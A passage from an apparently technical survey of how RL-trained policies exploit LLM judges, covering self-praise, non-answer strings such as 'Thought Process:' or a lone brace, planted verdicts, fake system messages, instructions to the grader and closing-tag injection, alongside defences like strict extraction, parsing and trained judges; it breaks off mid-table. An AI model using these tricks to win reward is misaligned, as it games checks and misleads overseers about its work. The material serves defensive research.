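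Su's policy learned its style on HotpotQA and also used it on SimpleQA. If developers train on several kinds of task at once, extracting answers for maths but letting a judge read full responses to other questions, a persuasive style could spread from those questions to the maths responses, even though it would earn no reward there.

### Other training runs with full-response judges

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed a policy that learned to vouch for its own work. They trained models on science questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read each full response and decided which criteria it met. One policy had first learned to imitate responses from a teacher model that could see the rubric.

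By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own quality. In one response that received full marks, the policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

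A second policy, which had learned from the teacher differently, dropped only from 0.894 to 0.889, but regrading could hardly have changed its score because the search had flagged just 1.7% of its responses. Extraction would not have been possible for either policy, because the rubric covers the content of a long explanation and there is no short answer to copy.

Policies can also exploit a judge's preference for length. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports very long replies, needless reaffirmation and repeated lines from policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of these exploits worked less well against a much stronger judge, which the developers had not used in training because of its cost.

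No published training run appears to have varied only extraction. Su changed several judge settings at once, and the two science policies differed in their preparation while the judge read the same kind of input for both. A clean test would start two runs from the same policy, with the same questions, judge and prompt. One run would send the judge the full response, and the other would send only the contents of the box. A separate checker not used for the reward could then count the wrong answers the judge accepted in each run. The argument for a benefit is sound when its premises hold, but the size of the benefit in training is unknown until someone runs such a test.

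### Persuasive text that stays in the responses

Extraction removes the reward for persuasive text but doesn't penalize it, so a policy that often produced boasts before training may still produce them afterwards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which means a boast in a correct response gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer.

On average, this credit doesn't make a useless boast more common. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of adding one after it has already boxed a correct answer. The update makes boasting more likely if the policy boasts and less likely if it doesn't. In a simple model of this choice, the increase is proportional to 0.9 and the decrease to 0.1. Weighted by how often each happens, they cancel: 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

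In an actual run, the updates for and against boasting may not cancel exactly. A lone success gets a large advantage, which also reinforces any boast it happens to include, so the policy's style can drift by chance.

Unlike text after the answer, text before it can affect what the policy puts in the box. If announcing a second check often leads the policy to do one, training will make the announcement more common because real checks help the policy reach correct answers. The policy may then also announce checks that it doesn't carry out.

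Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer indirect evidence on how a style spreads alongside good work. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, using a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. For each feature, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

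| Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step at which reward hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that tended to appear in good responses spread sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the work they accompany. But there were only a few runs, so the order could also reflect how often the policy produced each feature at the start. The judge's bonus for a feature also affects its spread, and a judge that sees only the answer field would not give a bonus for self-praise elsewhere in the response.

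The self-praise run ended with a score of 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a run without any bonus. Switching to extraction after such a run would end the reward for self-praise, but it would not directly train the policy to stop. A developer who wants plainer responses has to reward them separately. If a language model reads the full response to assign that reward, the policy can again influence the grader with text outside the extracted field.

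## Symbols, stock phrases and gibberish in place of an answer

Under strict extraction, the policy can reach the judge only through the answer field. The simplest way to abuse that field is to fill it with something that isn't an answer. On the question about the bag, where the reference answer is 3/10, the policy might box a colon, the word "Solution" or a run of random characters. A rule-based checker rejects all of these because none equals 3/10. Many LLM judges accept such strings surprisingly often, even though they should be just as easy for a judge to reject.

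### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large. They trained on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub collection, with four responses to each question. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and there was a surge in the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model.

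After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the training had gone very well.

To find out whether other judges had the same weakness, they chose ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each string replaced the whole response to every question in five test sets. Three sets cover maths (GSM8K, MATH, and 933 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students), and two cover many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). None of the strings contains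 an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one string on one test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The averages hide large differences between strings. General-Verifier, the small judge from the General-Reasoner project, almost never accepted the word "Solution", but it accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems and "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. GPT-4o's worst result was for "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K, and Claude's was for a blank space on MATH. One string that works is enough for a policy to exploit a judge, so the last column may be a better measure of the risk than the average.

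These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do better. In the November 2026 audit by Lyu and colleagues, a recent 35-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted essentially one of 14 test strings.

Blocking the ten strings would not help much, because a policy in training could switch to a similar phrase that isn't blocked. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the three English openers, and tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of the questions and "mental process" for 16.1%.

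### Why a judge might accept a non-answer

The cause is still uncertain. Zhao and colleagues' main hypothesis for large models is that the judge solves the question itself, finds that its solution matches the reference answer, and accepts the policy's response while mostly ignoring its content. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this and suspect that it also explains the high rates of the larger Qwen models.

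If they are right, false positives should be most common on questions that the judge can solve. Some of their other results allow a rough check. They ran four judges with two prompts, one asking for an immediate YES or NO and the other for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. With the second prompt, they took the majority of five replies. The table gives the average false positive rate (%) over the ten strings for the three maths sets, from easiest to hardest.

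| Judge and prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdict only | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning first | 87.6 | 51.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verdict only | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning first | 95.5 | 81.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, verdict only | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 77.9 | 42.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, verdict only | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
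| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 96.7 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

When the judges reason first, all four accept fewer strings as the problems get harder. This fits the hypothesis well, because a judge that works through a grade-school problem will usually reach the reference answer and may then credit the policy with it.

Immediate verdicts fit the self-solving hypothesis less well. Llama 3 8B accepted the strings on 82.0% of AIME problems, and it can't have solved most of those before writing anything. Claude 4, the model that suggested the hypothesis, accepted more strings on AIME (28.2%) than on GSM8K (4.7%). Self-solving may explain many errors by judges that reason, but other judges probably have another weakness as well.

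The judge may be treating the string as an unfinished answer and completing it. Huang and colleagues published a case in which the question was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the judge received only `{` from the policy. In its reasoning, the judge described the policy's answer as {0.3}, a set with one element, and judged it equivalent to 0.3. It seems to have filled in the missing number from the reference. However, a model's written reasoning is not always the cause of its verdict. In another of their cases, the judge copied a long string of gibberish and then simply declared it equivalent to 2039191.

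Judges may also have had little training on non-answers. Most responses they receive, in training or in use, contain some kind of answer, and many correct solutions begin with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." This is also a hypothesis, but it would explain why a fairly small number of extra training examples can help so much.

The layout of the prompt could make a judge more likely to accept these responses. Zhao and colleagues' general prompt puts the reference answer directly after the policy's text, so "Solution" followed by the reference might look like a short but complete solution. Swapping the two fields would be an easy way to test this. Layout can't be the whole explanation, though, because General-Verifier's prompt puts the reference first and that judge still accepts blank spaces.

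Instructions in the prompt did not prevent these errors. The general prompt instructed judges to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete, which covers a lone colon. General-Verifier's prompt instructed it not to solve the question itself.

### Training judges to reject non-answers

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train a judge with examples of responses that start but never reach an answer. They took 20,000 questions from an existing judge-training set, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. One typical sentence only states which three statistics about a set of donations the question asks for. They labelled these sentences NO and added them to the 160,000 examples already in the set. None of the ten test strings was among the new examples.

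They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B. Its average false positive rate on the ten strings was 0.1%, and its highest was 2.9%, for a colon on NaturalReasoning. Although the new examples were all sentences, the judge also learned to reject punctuation and blank spaces.

The new examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, which Zhao and colleagues call Multi-sub RM, started from the same Qwen model and was trained on only the original 160,000 examples. Its average was already 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untuned model under a slightly different prompt. Adding the truncated solutions mainly helped on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. A 32-billion-parameter version did worse there than the 7-billion one, at 3.6%.

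There is little sign that the extra negatives made the judge too likely to reject answers. Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did. On a separate benchmark of judging accuracy, it scored slightly lower on the standard questions (94.45% against 95.00%) and slightly higher on the hard ones (84.40% against 82.50%).

These tests used fixed strings, while a policy in training can keep trying new ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested this kind of remedy in reinforcement learning on MATH, where 5 of 10 runs collapsed with an ordinary judge and none of 10 did with a judge that had learned to reject such strings. Zhao and colleagues note that their own negative examples cover only the openings of solutions. Phrases from the end of a solution, where a model typically checks its work, might need separate negative examples.

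### Removing the question from the prompt

The second remedy, which needs no training, is to leave out the question and show the judge only the reference answer and the policy's text. This could help if judges go wrong by solving the question. Zhao and colleagues tried it with two judges that gave immediate verdicts. The table again gives average false positive rates in percent.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
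|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

Deleting the question from the prompt greatly improved the results on maths, which supports the self-solving hypothesis, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. The result for NaturalReasoning is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted a meaningless string about half the time without the question, so it must be making some other mistake on those items.

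Even on maths, the averages can hide a response that the judge often accepts. When Qwen2.5-7B was not given the question, it still accepted the word "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems, and a policy could learn to answer with that one word.

Leaving out the question can also make a judge reject correct answers. In the General-Reasoner example about a line in space, the judge needed the question to identify three bare expressions as the coordinates of a vector. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out for maths but advise caution elsewhere. They measured the effect only on false positives, so it's unclear how many correct answers a judge would wrongly reject. For most maths questions the number is probably small, because a judge can match 45° to π/4 without any information about the triangle they came from.

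### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found that a judge can grade ordinary answers more accurately without being safer. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to compare answers. To build the training data, they collected a strong model's responses to 1,000 maths questions and had GPT-4o label which were correct. The small model then graded the same responses several times, and they kept only the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o, which gave about 20,000 training examples.

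The researchers tested the fine-tuned judge on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept, which are the cases where a hybrid verifier needs a judge. After fine-tuning, the judge accepted 62% of the correct answers in this group, up from 49%, and its precision was 73%, up from 68%. But the training responses came from a strong model making a serious attempt at each question, so they probably included few non-answers.

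Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B using rewards from a hybrid of rules and this judge. To check these rewards, they compared them with rewards from GPT-4o, which they called the oracle, on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed.

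The policy had learned to exploit the judge in two main ways, by outputting either a single character, such as `{`, or a long run of gibberish. The judge accepted both, although the rules rejected them.

The best checkpoint of this run averaged 55.6 on the six maths benchmarks, hardly better than the 55.0 from rules alone. Using the original DeepSeek model as the judge, without fine-tuning, had given 57.3. On the harder Skywork-OR1 set, using the fine-tuned judge lowered the result from 58.7 to 55.5.

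Fine-tuning may well have made the judge easier to fool with a lone brace. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted `{` on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. But in Huang and colleagues' own tests, the acceptance rate for gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6% after fine-tuning.

The two training runs also used different prompts. The launch commands in Huang and colleagues' code documentation include the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt but not in the original judge's. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this difference is important. The original judge may have held up during training partly because it had no question to solve. Running the fine-tuned judge without the question would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of including the question.

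### Verdict only, or reasoning first

Huang and colleagues argue that their fine-tuned judge can be fooled because it writes out its reasoning before deciding, and a misleading string can steer that reasoning towards the wrong verdict. xVerify, a family of judges from Chen and colleagues, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues tested judges with single symbols and gibberish, the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted 0.2% of the symbols and none of the gibberish.

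They then trained a policy with this judge for 550 steps. At the seven reported checkpoints, the training reward was never more than 0.0036 above the oracle reward, and the gap did not grow. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end, slightly above the best earlier run's 20.4%.

GPT-4o also accepts some meaningless strings, so a small gap could mean that both judges were wrongly accepting the same outputs. The rising AIME score makes this unlikely, because a policy that had stopped answering would not get better at AIME. A more serious limitation is that this was one run, and it ended only about 100 steps after the point where the other run went wrong.

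The run is good evidence for xVerify but weaker evidence for immediate verdicts in general. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, Qwen2.5-72B also answered only YES or NO, and it accepted two-thirds of the strings. Asking the judges to reason lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate across all five test sets from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The tests with reasoning also used majority voting, which should reduce occasional mistakes but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes nearly every time.

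The robust judges xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM all give immediate verdicts, but their developers also trained all three on large sets of labelled comparisons. Ordinary chat models that give immediate verdicts can be very easy to fool. So can General-Verifier and Huang and colleagues' own judge, which both had special training but reason before giving a verdict. A judge may need both special training and immediate verdicts to be robust, or the training data may matter more than either. These judges were trained on different examples, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

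Huang and colleagues' second explanation allows for this. They suggest that training a judge to choose only between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Developers choosing a judge today can reasonably pick a specialised one that gives only a verdict, but they should test it on non-answers first. Telling a general chat model to skip its reasoning offers much less protection.

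### Conflicting results on judge size

The two groups disagree about whether larger judges are safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers therefore recommend medium-sized judges.

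Huang and colleagues tested most of the same models with 13 kinds of attack, which also included planted claims that the answer was correct. The attacks succeeded on average 6.2% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. The largest model, the safest in this test, accepted single symbols only 0.4% of the time, but in Zhao and colleagues' test it accepted a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems.

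Differences in the prompts could account for most of this. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for judges without special training leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense such as a random string. If they also used it for these attacks, their result for the 72-billion-parameter model should be compared with the 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues got on MATH after removing the question, and the two are close. Without the question, the larger of Zhao and colleagues' two judges was fooled no more often than the smaller one on all three maths sets, but still far more often on NaturalReasoning (50.1% against 2.3%).

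So a large general model may be a good judge for maths only if it doesn't see the question. Specialisation also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is the same size but built for solving maths problems, accepted single symbols 18.9% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test, so being good at maths evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing that an answer is missing.

### How the strings reached the judge

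Whether extraction would have prevented these failures depends on how the strings got into the judge's prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the policy's text filled a slot labelled "Solution Process", and they describe no step that extracts an answer first, which amounts to full-response grading. The collapsed policy wrote "Thought Process:" with no boxed answer, so it would have earned no reward under strict extraction that requires a box.

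The same rule would have blocked the strings in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which reached the judge through the fallback for responses without a boxed answer.

The collapse in Huang and colleagues' run is more worrying for anyone relying on extraction. In the published examples, the "Extracted Answer" slot in the judge's prompt contains the brace or the gibberish, so some kind of extraction had taken place. Neither the paper nor the code documentation specifies whether the text came from a real box or from a fallback, so it is unclear whether a stricter extraction program would have prevented the collapse.

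If the lone `{` came from a box, either the extraction was probably loose in one of two ways, or a cleaning step had removed the backslash from a literal `\{`. The first kind of loose extraction stops at the first closing brace, so it returns `{` when the policy writes `\boxed{{}`. A strict program that counts braces would find that this box never closes and return nothing. The second kind counts braces but returns whatever it has collected when the response ends, so it returns `{` if a response breaks off after `\boxed{{`. The gibberish could have been extracted without any of these flaws, because a box can hold almost any run of characters.

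Strict extraction therefore blocks two of the three routes. It can't stop a policy from writing `\boxed{:}` or `\boxed{Solution}`, because the program copies whatever is in the box and passes it to the judge. General-Verifier's prompt has a slot for a short "Student Answer", where the content of the box would go. In tests, "Thought process:" in that slot was marked correct on most AIME problems.

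Even so, strict extraction probably makes the stock phrases harder for a policy to discover. A policy writes "Let's solve this problem step by step." at the start of many responses, so under full-response grading it only needs to stop there. Under strict extraction, it has to put the phrase inside a box, which it would rarely do by chance.

A program can catch some of the remaining cases before calling the judge by rejecting any field that contains no letters or digits, such as one with only spaces, punctuation or braces. It should run this check before cleaning the LaTeX, because the correct answer might be `\infty` or `\emptyset`. If cleaning converts either one to a single symbol first, the check will wrongly reject it.

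A strict length limit deals with long gibberish, but a small deduction for length, like the one in General-Reasoner, is less useful. If the gibberish is the only one of eight responses to earn any reward, its advantage is 2.47 with or without the deduction, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

A simple filter can't catch the word "Solution" given in place of an answer, because many questions outside maths have one-word answers that it can't distinguish from a stock word. In chemistry, "solution" might be the correct answer. In these cases, the judge has to detect that the policy hasn't answered.

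## Claims, instructions and commentary written into the field

A policy can also put text about its answer in the answer field. The box might contain a claim that the answer is correct, or an instruction to the judge to give a particular verdict. An extraction program that counts braces to find the end of the box copies this text just as it copies 3/10. If the policy wraps the text in `\text{}`, the usual cleaning removes the wrapper and leaves plain prose for the judge.

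Extraction controls which part of the response reaches the judge, but the policy still decides what to write there. The judge receives the developer's instructions, the reference answer and the content of the box as one sequence of tokens, and only a heading such as "Student Answer" shows which tokens came from the policy. Web programmers had a similar problem when they pasted visitors' input into database queries, and they solved it by sending the query and the input separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from input. Chat models treat system and user messages differently, but a grading prompt usually puts the reference answer and the policy's answer in the same message.

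### Harmless words and persuasive ones

For the question about the bag, where the reference answer is 3/10, the policy could add words to the box in several ways:

- It could write a correct answer with harmless extra words, such as "the probability is 3/10".
- It could write a wrong answer with an argument for it, such as "9/25, since each draw has a 3/5 chance of being red".
- It could claim that the answer is correct without giving one.
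- It could write text that poses as an instruction to the judge, or as a verdict that someone has already reached.

The judge should accept only "the probability is 3/10", but rules a developer writes against the other three tend to reject this one too.

A reference answer is a good defence against persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, because the judge can compare the two answers directly and reject 9/25 when the reference is 3/10. Without a reference, such arguments can be very effective. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy trained on grade-school maths with rewards from a judge that had no reference answers. In three of five runs, the share of responses that the judge passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that matched the true answer stayed near 24%. On wrong answers from two of these runs, the false positive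 rate of a small Qwen judge that had not supplied the reward also rose, from 34.5% to more than 61%.

When the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, the risk that an argument in the field will sway the judge is probably much lower for numbers. It may be higher when the reference is a phrase, because the judge then has to decide whether the answer means the same thing, and an argument can influence that decision.

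### A test with planted claims and instructions

Huang and colleagues tested how 16 judges with a reference answer respond to claims and instructions. They prepared 13 kinds of adversarial text, most in several versions. For each of 471 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, they picked one version of each kind at random and presented it to the judge as the extracted answer. Because the text goes directly into the answer slot, the results also apply to strict extraction.

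Two of the 13 kinds are the single symbols and gibberish that the policy had discovered in training. Most of the others are claims, verdicts and instructions, some in another language, in look-alike Unicode letters, or inside HTML or LaTeX markup. The table gives acceptance rates, as a percentage of questions, for six of the judges and six kinds of text. An "unfinished reason" is a claim that the answer is correct, followed by a justification that breaks off.

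| Judge | Single verdict word | Claim with an unfinished reason | Claim of authority | Planted verdict | Instruction to the grader | Fake system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.7 | 77.9 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.2 | 37.8 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| General-Verifier | 6.2 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
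| The team's fine-tuned judge | 11.5 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 16.1 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even the start of an explanation seems to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-72B almost never accepted a verdict word alone, but it accepted more than a third of the claims that included the beginning of an explanation.

Judges built for maths accepted these claims much more often than general models of the same size. The rates were 77.9% against 12.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 61.6% against 7.6% at 7 billion, and 37.8% against 0.0% at 72 billion. Training on worked solutions may lead a model to treat such a sentence as a sign that the answer before it is correct, but the test can't confirm this. Larger general models were not always more reliable, since the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters accepted 16.6% of the claims while those with 14 and 72 billion accepted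 none.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted a fake system message on one question in ten but rarely accepted anything else. By contrast, General-Verifier often accepted claims and rarely accepted instructions. It accepted planted verdicts on only 3.6% of questions, even though they used the exact wording of its own verdicts.

Planted verdicts can also cause errors when a program reads the judge's reply. A judge that reasons in writing may quote the content of the box, and a program that takes the first verdict it finds would then record the policy's verdict as the judge's. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by taking the last verdict in the reply and counting an unreadable reply as a rejection.

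Even the good results need some caution, because with 471 questions a measured rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The rates are also averages over the versions of each text. Claims with an unfinished reason fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9% of the time on average, but one version that Lyu and colleagues tested on the same judge succeeded on 90% of questions. Across the judges they tested, a single string's rate differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

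A policy can learn to use such claims. Lyu and colleagues put one into 1.8% of a policy's fine-tuning examples, then trained the policy against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The policy was exploiting the claim by step 60 in one run and step 50 in the other. As in their other runs, the claims came without a box, so under strict extraction the policy would have had to learn to add a box.

Planted claims may be a smaller problem with recent judges, though researchers wrote the tested strings with older judges in mind. The team also tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a fake system message on 0.6% of questions, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted a verdict word on 0.4%. Neither accepted any other planted claim, verdict or instruction, although Qwen3.6-35B still accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of questions.

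Huang and colleagues did not include wrong answers accompanied by arguments, so their test leaves open how well an argument works inside the field.

### Code in a message field

The policy in *Gaia2* learned to get past the judge with increasingly complex code, without any planted examples. The benchmark's agents do tasks on a simulated phone, and a verifier compares their actions with those that human annotators planned. Some parts of an action, such as an email's ID, must match exactly. The judge reads only the free text of an action, along with the user's task and the annotators' version of the text.

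In the search tasks, the free text is the message in which the agent gives its answer. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. In the published example, the agent announces the result, but in place of a name it writes a long template of nested conditions that looks like code for counting events. Nothing runs this code, so the message contains no answer. The style check that stopped the exploit was the same for every task, and the developers do not report how many good messages it rejected.

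The judge in *Gaia2* had a reference and read only one field, much like a judge under strict extraction, but it still accepted text with no answer in it. That field was a message to a user in an agent task, which can be long and take many forms. A maths box normally holds a few characters, so nested code would be easy to spot there and a length limit would block it.

Giving a procedure in place of a result also works in very short answers. If the question is 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference is 0.3, the policy can copy the sum from the question into the box. The sum equals 0.3, so a judge would be right to call it equivalent, and a rule-based checker that does algebra would accept it too. To prevent this, the developer has to require the answer to be simplified as well as equivalent.

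*Gaia2* also supports giving the judge as little to decide as possible. On 450 hand-labelled agent runs, a verifier that combined exact checks with a language model had a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.53 when the same model judged everything from a single prompt.

### Limits on what the field may contain

Developers can restrict the field before the judge reads it, but every restriction costs some correct answers.

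A length limit stops long arguments and code. It does little against planted claims, because most of those in Huang and colleagues' test are shorter than 100 characters, and a verdict word is shorter than many correct answers. A limit based on the length of the reference is stricter, but it can reject correct answers. If the reference is `2^{100}`, a policy that correctly writes out all 31 digits would exceed a limit of three times the reference's seven characters.

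Restricting the characters is more effective. Allowing only digits, operators, brackets and a short list of LaTeX commands blocks almost every sentence, but it also blocks "no solution", which is sometimes the correct answer. It even rejects −3 if the policy types a proper minus sign and the list contains only the hyphen. Small differences like this can cause most of a checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one configuration's failures on the equivalent answers it was supposed to handle.

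Blocking particular words or patterns is a weaker form of the same idea. A filter for "correct" misses the word when it is written in look-alike Unicode letters, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge accepted verdicts in such letters on 24.4% of questions. The program can convert these letters to ordinary ones first, but a common form of this conversion also turns 5² into 52. Policies can also switch to other patterns. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two training runs with a rule against the pattern the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited a different one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

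The strictest option is to parse the field with a program that converts the content into a number or an expression, prints it in a standard form, and sends only that to the judge. No sentence reaches the judge intact. For example, a parser that reads each letter as a variable turns "correct" into the product c²eor²t. Other parsers treat the whole word as one variable and print it unchanged, so the program should also reject any variable that appears in neither the question nor the reference answer.

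Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested answer extraction and strict parsing on simple arithmetic. A deliberately faulty checker that used the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and reading numbers strictly reduced it to zero. On a separate set of 100 responses, a strict parser could read only 76, compared with 90 for the widely used library Math-Verify. The strict parser still accepted all 40 correct answers in that set, but answers to harder questions vary more, so it might reject some correct ones there. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses rejected by rule-based checkers, which found that 38.5% were correct. These had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A parser would also reject "4.9 N·m" if it didn't know the units.

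Parsing gives the most protection for answers that need a judge least, because a program can often compare two answers once both are parsed into expressions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* therefore uses a program to check criteria that have been assigned a type, such as an expression, a time or a list, and leaves only the rest to a judge. The method also doesn't let the extracting model reduce a complex criterion to a true-or-false value, since the program would then be checking that model's opinion instead of something the policy wrote.

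In a hybrid verifier, planted claims reach the judge along with correct answers written in unusual forms. When the reference is a number, the developer can send the judge only answers that the program could parse but not match, and reject all prose. This rule blocks every planted claim in words, but it also rejects correct answers such as "none" for 0 and "1.2 million" for 1,200,000. It offers no protection when the reference is a word. On a yes-or-no question, a verdict word is an ordinary answer, and a policy that always writes "yes" will be right about half the time if the references are evenly split.

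When the field has to allow prose, the developer can tell the judge to treat it as untrusted data. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to write proofs with the help of textbooks. Their prompt tells the judge to treat everything in the proof as content to evaluate and to ignore any text meant to change the grading standard. They did not test this instruction separately. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a warning about persuasion helped only in some cases.

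A warning about instructions also doesn't cover a plain claim, which contains no instruction. Kong and colleagues address this by telling the judge to accept a statement only if the proof justifies it. That is reasonable for proofs, but even a correct short answer has no justification in the field. A warning may also make the judge less likely to accept correct answers phrased as commands, such as "exit the loop" when the question asks what a line of code does.

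They also have the judge review each proof eight times and reward it only if all eight reviews find no error. If the reviews are independent, a planted claim that fools the judge 30% of the time will pass all eight less than 0.01% of the time. A claim that fools it 95% of the time will pass all eight 66% of the time, and so will a correct answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time. But reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that even nine different frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

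If tags mark the field, the policy can write a closing tag inside it and continue with text that appears to come from the developer. It can also start a new line and add a fake heading and reference answer. Replacing line breaks with spaces prevents the fake heading and doesn't affect most LaTeX, although it can ruin an answer written in Python. Deleting anything that looks like a tag is riskier. If the answer is "x < −2 or x > 2", a simple filter deletes everything from the first angle bracket to the second, and the judge receives "x 2". Replacing angle brackets with words such as "less than" is safer because it preserves the answer's meaning and prevents the policy from closing the tag.

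## Several candidates and hedged answers in one field

A policy can gain unearned reward without making any false claim about its answer, by putting more answers in the answer field than the question allows. If its attempts at a counting question sometimes give 3 and sometimes 5, it can box "3 or 5". If either matches the reference answer, the judge has to decide whether to accept a response that also contains a wrong one.

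### Right and wrong uses of the same words

Four kinds of content can look alike in the answer box. A list of rival candidates gives several answers to a question that has only one. A range or description covers the true answer without stating it. A conditional answer gives different results under different assumptions. A multi-part answer gives several values because the question asks for several. A range or conditional answer is hedged when it is loose enough to fit several possible answers.

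The wording alone doesn't show which kind the judge is looking at:

| Question | Reference | Answer in the field | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
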